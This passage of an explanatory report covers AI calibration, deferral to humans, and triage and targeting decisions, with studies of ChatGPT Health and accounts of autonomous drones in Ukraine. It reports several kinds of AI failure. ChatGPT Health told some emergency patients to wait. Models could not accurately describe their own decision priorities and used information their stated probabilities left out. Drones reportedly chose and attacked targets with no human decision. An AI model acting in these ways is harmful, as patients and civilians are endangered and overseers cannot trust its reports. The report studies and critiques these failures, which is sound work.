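A system is calibrated if, for every probability *p* that it gives, the event happens in a share *p* of the cases that receive it:

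P(event | stated probability = *p*) = *p*

Discrimination ignores the stated values and depends only on their order. Writing s⁺ for the score of a random case with the event and s⁻ for a random case without it:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, where *y* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

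Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three systems assess the same ten patients, five of whom have sepsis. Each system is named after the probabilities it gives.

| Patients | Have sepsis? | 80/20 system | 99/1 system | 50/50 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | No | 80% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | Yes | 20% | 1% | 50% |
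| 4 | No | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.25 |

There are 25 ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who does not. The 80/20 system ranks 16 of those pairs correctly, ties 8 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80. The 99/1 system ranks the patients identically, so it has the same AUROC. The 80/20 system is calibrated, because sepsis is present in four of the five patients it put at 80% and one of the five it put at 20%. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. The 99/1 system's probabilities are far too extreme, and its two mistakes each incur almost the maximum penalty, giving a Brier score of (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.196.

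The 50/50 system is perfectly calibrated, since half of the patients have sepsis, but it is useless. A vendor who advertises only calibration could be selling such a system. Ten patients are far too few to test calibration in practice, because one more or one fewer case of sepsis among the five patients given an 80% probability would change the observed rate to 100% or 60%.

### Passing unclear cases to a person

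Calibration matters most when a system has to decide whether to act. Under a deferral rule, the system acts if its confidence is above a set threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. With two possible answers, confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability of one of them. If the system estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, it therefore has 80% confidence that the patient does not have sepsis.

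Deferral is very useful when it works. Suppose a calibrated system assesses 100 patients, 80 with 99% confidence and 20 with 60% confidence, and defers to a doctor when its confidence is below 90%. It makes about one mistake on the 80 patients it handles itself, and would have made about eight on the other 20. By seeing only a fifth of the patients, the doctor has the chance to prevent about eight of the nine expected errors.

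Under the same threshold, the 80/20 system refers all ten patients in the table to a doctor, which saves no work but does no harm. The 99/1 system refers none of them, including a patient with sepsis whom it sends to the waiting room with 99% confidence. No doctor reviews that case, because the rule is meant to spare doctors the high-confidence ones. Raising the threshold to 98% would change nothing, since the system's confidence was above 98% in both of its errors.

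A hospital that notices the problem can correct it by checking past cases. If the system was right in only 80% of the cases where it reported 99% confidence, the hospital can relabel that output as 80%. The correction works as long as new patients resemble the old ones. Under distribution shift, the system may be confidently wrong about a kind of patient missing from the records the hospital checked, just as the truck classifier was about the school bus. A system that defers to people only when its confidence is low may therefore fail to hand over the cases where people would most want to take over.

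Epic's advice on the first hour is a cruder kind of deferral, but it is safer in one respect, because it tells hospitals to disregard the score whenever a key measurement is missing, however high or low the score is. Engineers can write similar rules for other cases, such as a camera with a dirty lens or a patient younger than anyone in the training data. These rules cover only problems that somebody foresaw, and they can send a lot of work back to people, as Michigan's 30% shows.

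People can be confidently wrong too. The Californian nurses who gave too low a rating to a third of the patients needing life-stabilising treatment presumably did not doubt most of those ratings. But a colleague may catch such a mistake.

To defer a decision, a system must also be able to reach a person who can make it. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects weapons that use AI to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty. A car that cannot identify a shape beside a van can at least slow down while it collects more images. A drone with a jammed radio link cannot ask a commander, so its only safe option when the situation is unclear is not to attack.

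### Telling people apart on the battlefield

Software that labels something "infantry" classifies it by appearance. The law of war also requires an attacker to consider what the person is doing and what condition he is in. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, though he still wears the same uniform. Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms and conduct of hostilities division at the International Committee of the Red Cross, raised these cases in remarks reported by Savage Minds. He added that civilians can enter the area where a weapon is operating, and that the weapon may encounter a situation nobody anticipated.

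Developers could train a classifier on pictures of raised hands. A wounded man lying still is harder to identify, because from above he looks much like a rifleman taking cover. Intentions are even harder to recognise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an armed system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. Even if a system labels everything correctly, someone must still judge whether an attack would be proportionate.

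Current systems are good at finding military equipment. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a report on AI in the war by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The range of automatic target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and the software can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry. Developers also design it to spot decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. The summary gives no error rate for these tasks. Its best-known figure, a rise in drone hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, is for software that steers towards a target in the last stage of flight, usually after a pilot has picked it. That figure doesn't measure whether the target was correctly identified.

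Military classifiers have to deal with deliberate deception, which a hospital's sepsis model does not. An army can learn which features an enemy's classifier relies on and build plywood tanks that have them. It can also disguise a real tank as a farm vehicle, which gives the other side a reason to let its software identify farm vehicles as targets on weaker evidence.

CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that located, selected and attacked targets by itself. Later reports from 2026 describe several that come close to doing this or go further.

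| Case | What people chose | What the software did | Evidence that it told people apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | An area | Chose targets and attacked | None |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Not reported | Chose targets | None reported |
| Ukrainian interceptor, Kharkiv region | One Russian drone | Recognised it on approach and steered | Not needed, as nobody was aboard |
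| Ukrainian vehicle tests, September 2026 | Whether to use the technology | Locked on to a moving vehicle and hit it | None: the targets were vehicles |
| Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | Chose the object to hit | None |

The Chasiv Yar test is the most striking of these and has the thinnest evidence. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human input into the final decision. The claim is plausible, since Mykhailo Fedorov, then recently removed as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested systems in Crimea that select targets independently. But it comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an obvious interest in showing that his drones work well,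 and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Gisel has told reporters that there is no "confirmed evidence" that anyone has used autonomous weapons to target people directly.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, it also shows how little the drones had to recognise. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. He doesn't describe the drones distinguishing a soldier who is fighting from one who is giving up, or a soldier from a civilian. The operators made the distinction beforehand by choosing a place where they expected to find only enemy troops.

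The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia attack is much better, though nearly all of it came through Ukrainian sources. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station on 6 July and select its exact target there without human input. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, and the onboard computers, a cheap Nvidia model, were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said that the code listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Times reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed people does not appear in Kramer's article.

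The drone missed the petrol station, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The immediate failure was in the flying, because the drone did not mistake anybody for a propane tank. But none of the reports mentions that the software was trained to recognise bystanders or to break off an attack when people were near. Because the operators had chosen a petrol station in a city, civilians would have been in danger even if the software had recognised every tank.

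Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, an expert Kramer interviewed, described the drone as a tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A simulated street contains only what its programmers put there, so real streets will differ from the drone's training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights, because experience with self-driving cars shows that some faults appear only on real roads.

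The Ukrainian cases that are better supported by public evidence require less of the software. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a system in which the operator clicks on a Russian attack drone, and the interceptor flies to it and recognises it on the final approach. The system automates 95% of the engagement, but the remaining 5% includes choosing the target, which has no crew. In the September tests, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Ukraine's defence ministry said that a person decides whether to use the technology.

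Restricting the area is a safeguard that militaries used long before AI. It works if the operators know who is in the area and if nobody enters or surrenders before the weapon strikes. A drone that hits an isolated trench two minutes after launch may meet both conditions, but one that searches for an hour near a road probably will not. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that if a drone is sent 200 kilometres on its own, an error on the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

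Some experts argue the opposite, that weapons should be required to carry AI. They point out that an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. A drone that can recognise a propane tank could probably also be trained to recognise a crowd and turn away, which would be an improvement on an unguided bomb. But the public reports on these drones describe only what developers trained them to find, so they do not show whether anyone has built and tested that ability.

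### Gathering information

A decision-maker can act, pass the case on, or find out more. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients like the man who complains of indigestion are having a heart attack, and that a nurse orders an electrocardiogram. It looks abnormal in 14 of the 100 and normal in the other 86. Of those with an abnormal result, 60% are having a heart attack, compared with 2% of those with a normal one. This quick test turns an unclear case into a fairly urgent one or a fairly safe one. The figures are invented, but any test is worth its cost and delay only if some result would change what happens next.

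Choosing that test is a separate skill. Epic's model lacks it, since it only scores what staff have already entered and cannot order the missing blood count. Most medical examinations of AI do not assess it, because they present the whole case at the start, and whoever wrote the case has already decided which details matter.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a benchmark Microsoft built to test this skill directly. A doctor or an AI system begins with a short summary of a patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question. Each medical test has a price. Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, uses a general-purpose model to play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and revise their views as results come in.

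Microsoft published the main results in the journal Science in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine correctly 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. MAI-DxO's higher accuracy did not come from ordering every test, since its tests cost an estimated half to one-third as much as the physicians' tests.

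Most of the system's ability came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases. The panel added about four percentage points and saved roughly $3,000 a case, but brought no significant gain on the emergency cases. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The physicians worked alone, whereas a real hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or a team, so their 36% is a poor estimate of what medicine achieves on them. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the AI still scored more than 30 points higher than the physicians on those.

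Some of the simulation's many omissions matter particularly for triage. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the emergency cases all came from patients who were later admitted to the hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. The test therefore left out a triage nurse's hardest task, which is to pick out the few dangerous cases from the many people who will go home. The benchmark also excluded patients who went straight to intensive care.

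The conversations were written exchanges between two computer programs. When a file did not contain the answer to a question, the gatekeeper could make one up. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or hide how much they drink, and a nurse may notice that a man is sweating before anyone thinks to ask. The reference diagnoses were also imperfect. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected 13. A similar error rate in the other cases would make the scores of both the machine and the physicians less reliable, but would be unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. The benchmark did not measure whether treatment was safe or what happened to patients, so it cannot show how many lives the better diagnoses would have saved.

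In another study, published in Science in April, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Because the records were untidy and came from a working hospital, the result partly answers the complaint about simulation. But TechSpot notes that the model read only text, with no images, sounds or nonverbal cues. People had also collected all of that text.

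One study tested how well AI chooses questions for simulated patients, and the other tested how well it reads real patients' records. Microsoft now plans to test both skills together at Beth Israel. Consenting patients will talk directly to the system while receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

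## Turning an estimate of danger into an action

A system can judge a patient's condition correctly and still make the choice that kills him. Suppose software correctly estimates a 20% chance that the man with indigestion needs emergency care. Whether to send him to hospital also depends on how much worse it would be to leave him at home with a heart attack than to send him in unnecessarily.

### The referral threshold

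Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, deals with this by putting a cost on each error. Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Over many such patients, the average costs of the two choices are:

Keep at home: *p* × C(missed emergency)

Send to hospital: (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

Sending the patient in is the better choice when its average cost is lower, which happens whenever *p* is above this threshold:

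p* = C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(missed emergency)]

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed emergency is relative to a false alarm. If it is *R* times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *R*). The table applies this to the man with a 20% chance, with the harm of a false alarm set to 1.

| Missed emergency : false alarm | Threshold | Average cost of keeping him home | Average cost of sending him in | Better choice |
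|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Home |
| 4:1 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 10:1 | 1/11, about 9% | 2.0 | 0.8 | Hospital |
| 100:1 | 1/101, about 1% | 20 | 0.8 | Hospital |

Two doctors can therefore agree completely about the man's heart and still disagree about where he should spend the night.

The same arithmetic applies to braking and firing. If failing to brake for a child is 100 times as bad as braking for a shadow, a car should brake whenever the chance of a child is above about 1%. For a weapon, a false alarm is usually the worse error. If hitting a farm truck is ten times as bad as letting an army truck go, the operator should fire only when the chance of an army truck is above about 91%. With these invented ratios, an 80% probability is enough to send the patient in and to brake, but not to fire.

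The same method works with a third option, such as calling a doctor. Suppose wrongly keeping a patient at home has a loss of 10, sending him in needlessly has a loss of 1, and calling has a loss of 0.3. If the doctor always decides correctly, keeping the patient at home has a lower expected loss than calling only if *p* is below 3%, and sending him in has a lower expected loss than calling only if *p* is above 70%. The man with a 20% chance falls in between, so the system should call.

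The formula also shows why a bad decision is hard to diagnose. A system may keep the man at home because it puts his risk at 5% when the true figure is 20%, or because it correctly estimates 20% but treats the two errors as equally bad. Someone who sees only the decision can't tell which mistake the system made, although each needs a different fix.

### Patients whom ChatGPT Health told to wait

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives the public health guidance. Within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai. A team led from Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health within days of the launch.

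In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with one version that included test results and one that gave only symptoms and history. This made 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions. They ran every vignette in 16 variations, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. For each of the 960 resulting prompts, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to set the right level, or two acceptable ones.

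The chatbot did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right for 93% of the patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who should see one within 24–48 hours. But it advised seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home, and it under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies by advising a visit within 24–48 hours.

The chatbot's explanations often identified the danger. In one emergency, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes had blood tests that met the definition of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one reply, the chatbot named the condition, called it early or mild, noted that the patient was alert and could keep fluids down, and advised an appointment within two days. Another patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had only partly helped. The chatbot identified a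 raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reason to wait.

In the journal's peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the chatbot's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. They found no significant link between confidence and accuracy among responses to the same vignette. A rule that passed low-confidence cases to a person would have let most of these errors through.

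A separate safeguard, a banner with a crisis line that the service was supposed to show to people who described suicidal thoughts, had a similar problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes of this kind, and the banner appeared in only four. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 variations when the vignette gave no test results, but in none when the vignette included normal results, which have no bearing on the danger.

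### What the 52% rests on

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes, each presented in 16 variations. The study's supplement shows that these four vignettes describe just two conditions. It also reports four textbook emergencies that the researchers added later in January.

| Condition | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
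| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

A single asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Without it, the miss rate for the original emergencies would be 5 in 32, or 16%. If the asthma scenario stayed and the textbook cases were added, the rate would be 33 in 192, or 17%. Changing a patient's race or adding a dismissive relative produces a near-copy of a case, so the 64 responses carry much less information than 64 different emergencies would. One of the journal's reviewers objected for this reason that the model was not truly facing 960 tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the emergency sample was small but replied that the failures were not ambiguous. Their study is good evidence that this product could repeatedly tell a patient in danger to wait, but it can't show how often the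 product did so across emergencies in general.

The study also reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift in the chatbot's answer when friends or relatives played symptoms down, a figure that needs even more care. It applies only to the 30 borderline vignettes for which the physicians had accepted two neighbouring levels. In these vignettes, such comments raised the share of responses that departed from the chatbot's usual answer from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). That is a fourfold increase, and a plain odds ratio, the odds of a shift with the comment divided by the odds without it, would be about 4.5. The published 11.7 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between vignettes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

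The shifts also went both ways, with 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care. Only 3 of all 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians accepted. In the clear cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the comment, but the difference could easily be chance. The comment influenced the chatbot, but the study does not show that it caused missed emergencies.

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed support for that complaint. The researchers gave six leading models the four emergency vignettes, without the variations, in several formats. With the original prompt, which demanded a single letter and ruled out clarifying questions, the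 models under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when they kept the patient's words but demanded a letter.

Every one of those misses was an answer that the scorers had mapped to "within 24–48 hours", so the 50% is weaker confirmation of the original result than it appears. The answers about asthma and ketoacidosis without test results typically told patients to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to the emergency room if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check. The four-level scale has no category for such advice. The physician who audited the scoring also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency room, and if that is right, most of the original 33 misses were not misses.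 But this was one physician's judgment against that of three who had worked from guidelines. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health.

Conditional advice can also fail. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reported occasional chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that anxiety was very likely and listed warning signs that would call for emergency care. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the reply made escalation secondary when the patient's history already called for immediate guidance. Checking for warning signs first is worth the delay only if the check is quick and the patient will act on the result.

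### Separating the estimate from the decision

To find out whether such failures come from poor estimates or poor priorities, researchers have to measure the two separately. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this with the ChatGPT Health vignettes. In one query, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another, with no access to the first answer, they asked only whether the patient should go to the emergency room now. Some decision prompts set no priority, while others gave one of seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. The researchers tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families at three reasoning settings each, for a total of 18 configurations. Higher settings let a model reason longer before it answers.

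They then ran the threshold formula backwards. If a model sends in nearly everyone it gives more than a 9% chance of an emergency, and almost nobody below that, it behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Actual decisions don't divide so cleanly, so the researchers fitted the threshold that best reproduced them. That threshold matched roughly 80% to 100% of each configuration's decisions.

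The main analysis left out 384 cases in which the physicians had accepted either the emergency room or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. That left 576 cases, including the 64 clear emergencies. The models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, ranked these patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. The other models, when given no stated priority, caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the product's under-triage came from an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary visits rather than an inability to tell who was in danger.

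Whether that preference was wrong depends partly on how many users have emergencies. Suppose a cautious model catches every emergency but has a 28% false-alarm rate. In the test, where one patient in nine had an emergency, replacing ChatGPT Health with this model would add about 3 unnecessary visits for each extra emergency caught. If only 1 user in 100 had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, it would add about 34. Someone who considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the cautious model for the test patients but ChatGPT Health for the users with the lower emergency rate. Someone who considers it fifty times as bad should prefer the cautious model for both groups.

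Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it referred by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Across all the models, stating these ratios could raise the share of emergencies caught to about 100%, but with more false alarms.

A high threshold may not have been the only problem, because GPT-5-mini improved without producing more false alarms, and lowering a threshold normally increases them. Yamin and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, though the gap was much smaller on a larger set of cases. They suggest that the product may not have followed any consistent priority. If so, it told some patients to wait because it applied its own estimates unevenly, and changing how it weighed missed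 emergencies against false alarms would not fully correct that.

The AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 was calculated from the same two emergency conditions as the original 52%, and it leaves out the borderline patients, who are the hardest to rank. When Yamin and colleagues added the borderline and textbook cases and counted both as emergencies, the AUROC fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. This is still good, but calling the borderline cases emergencies is debatable, since the physicians had accepted a doctor's visit within two days for those patients.

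### Problems that a stated priority leaves unsolved

Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so applying a threshold of 1/11 to those probabilities doesn't produce a true 10:1 policy. If a model estimates an 8% risk for patients whose real risk is 40%, it will keep them at home while appearing to follow a cautious rule. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital collect a modest number of its own reviewed cases and pick the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of errors on them. This can work even with distorted probabilities if the model still ranks patients correctly and the distortion stays the same over time.

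The models' default priorities varied a lot, from moderately to strongly weighted towards safety, depending on both the model and its reasoning setting. A hospital that upgrades its software, or lowers the reasoning setting to save money, may therefore change its triage policy without meaning to.

Not every model adopted the ratio it was given, either. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed it closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted when they answered without reasoning. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction at every setting but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100:1.

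Yamin and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on ChatGPT Health because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer accessible, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. The models' defaults leaned towards safety, whereas the product leaned strongly away from it. The difference could come from the undisclosed instructions, the four-level answer format or something else.

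A hospital can't simply ask a model which priority it follows, either. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on four diagnostic tasks. Every model struggled to describe the cost ratios that best explained its own decisions. The models also had trouble adopting requested ratios. The better results in the July study may reflect newer models or a different task.

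The method assumes that a stated probability reflects the information a model uses when it decides. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption. If a 20% risk estimate captures everything a model has detected about a patient, then among all patients given that estimate, the model's decisions should not help predict who is ill. The decisions did help, so the models were using information that their stated probabilities left out. The effect was small in the strongest models, which makes the method reasonable for them and more doubtful for weaker ones.

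### Whether models have a stable attitude to risk

If a model were reliably cautious or bold, a hospital could measure this once and allow for it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, triaging simulated patients and investing money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose an action on a scale from cautious to aggressive. Comparing the rating with the action shows how boldly a participant acts at a given level of perceived danger, whether or not the perception is accurate.

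Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone and triage rankings was weak and not statistically significant. Leaving out an exception after seeing the results makes any pattern look more consistent, and a buyer would not have known in advance which model would be the exception.

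A stable order is also less useful than a stable threshold, because it shows a hospital which model is more cautious but not at what risk either will send a patient in. Sun and colleagues found that the models' sensitivity, or how sharply their choices changed as perceived danger rose, did not carry over between tasks. A developer therefore can't set a safe triage threshold by watching how a model flies a drone, or the reverse.

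The models also had a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. That makes them more predictable as a group, but it removes a safeguard that a ward gets from having both bold and cautious doctors, who are likely to question each other's decisions.

### Where the answer goes wrong inside the model

Researchers can also look for the missing step in a model's internal activity. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, studied three small open models on the same 60 vignettes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to detect whether a case might need emergency care. While the models processed the patient description, the probe separated urgent from non-urgent cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. The AUROC was lower just before each model produced its answer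 letter.

| Model | Probe's AUROC while the model reads the case | Probe's AUROC just before the answer letter | Effect of multiple choice on accuracy, compared with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 17 points worse |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 10 points better |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 7 points better |

The last two columns do not fit the idea that the models recognise the emergency but lose that information before they decide, although the probe results seem to support it. The model that kept the most information about urgency did worse with multiple choice, while Qwen, whose information seemed to vanish, did slightly better (though this could be chance). Qwen must have been using something that the probe missed. A probe shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information, not that the model acts on it. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues altered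 the internal features most closely tied to the answer format in the smallest model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. Their work identifies a promising place to look in small models, but it does not explain what went wrong in ChatGPT Health.

### Lack of ability or wrong priority

Ketoacidosis is the clearest case of a chatbot failing to act consistently on a danger it could identify. ChatGPT Health sent all 16 patients who described only symptoms to the emergency room, which it could hardly have done without identifying the condition as urgent. But it sent only 11 of the 16 who also supplied blood tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that reassuring results elsewhere in the tests, such as normal kidney function, led it to recommend waiting for the other five. Whatever the cause, it did not apply a consistent rule to nearly identical patients.

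The asthma scenario looks more like a matter of priority. The chatbot listed the warning signs but advised waiting almost every time, and at least one physician thought an emergency room was not clearly necessary. If missing an emergency is considered bad enough, the patient should go in anyway. Since asthma produced 28 of the 33 misses, an unstated or badly chosen priority, together with a disputed label, probably explains most of the 52%.

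Most of these models can't give calibrated probabilities, and some can't consistently apply a stated threshold. These are their clearest weaknesses, and they are narrower than a lack of medical knowledge. Vignettes may hide another weakness because they supply the relevant facts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training teaches models to continue the text they are given and to be helpful, but not to notice what is missing. If so, a model may know which question would reveal an emergency and still not ask it. Stating in the prompt how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm cannot make up for a symptom that nobody mentioned.

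Stating a priority is still the easiest of these fixes, but someone has to choose the number. A remote clinic, a crowded city hospital and a parent with a sick child at midnight could reasonably choose different ones. OpenAI has not published the instructions behind ChatGPT Health, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone chose a number for its users.

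## Weighing lives and judging when force is justified

A cost ratio settles how cautious to be with one patient, but not which of two patients to save. Suppose two wounded soldiers reach a field hospital whose only surgeon can operate on just one of them in time. The man with a leg wound is 55 and arrived first. He has a 90% chance of surviving with surgery and a 50% chance without it. The man with a chest wound is 20 and has a 30% chance with surgery and a 5% chance without it. The older man can expect to live another 25 years if he survives, and the younger man another 60.

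| Rule | What it compares | Who gets the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0.95 expected survivors if the leg comes first, 0.80 if the chest does | Leg wound |
| Save the most years of life | 10 extra years expected for the older man, 15 for the younger | Chest wound |
| Treat the worst off first | A 50% chance without surgery against 5% | Chest wound |
| First come, first served | Time of arrival | Leg wound |

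All four rules have serious defenders. Saving the most years favours the young, and treating the worst off first can occupy the surgeon with a man who will probably die anyway. First come, first served favours whoever had the faster ambulance, though nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Better predictions would not end the disagreement, because a person would still have to pick the rule even if software got every number in the table right.

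### Copying trusted medics

In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, launched In the Moment, a programme for decisions of this kind. Developers normally test an AI system against an answer key, but no such key exists when experts disagree about the right answer. DARPA (2022) therefore proposed to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted human decision-makers. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with triage in small military units and then move on to mass casualties.

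Researchers give a medic a series of dilemmas and score the answers on a few attributes. "Merit focus" measures how much the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and "affiliation focus" measures how much the medic favours their own unit. Two more attributes cover the medic's personal safety and the choice between treating current patients and searching for others. The medic's scores become the algorithm's target. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and the algorithm then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the target.

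Suppose a thief and a bystander who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the target for merit focus is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rates treating the bystander first at 0.9 and treating the thief first at 0.1, the ratings are 0.1 and 0.7 away from the target, so the bystander goes first because that rating is closer. With a target of 0.2, the thief would go first. *ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates a related system that, when its users set it to reward moral desert, treated a person who had tried to stop a thief before the thief. The triage dataset behind that work, from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), also covers attributes such as fairness and aversion to risk, which its builders chose based partly on interviews with triage experts.

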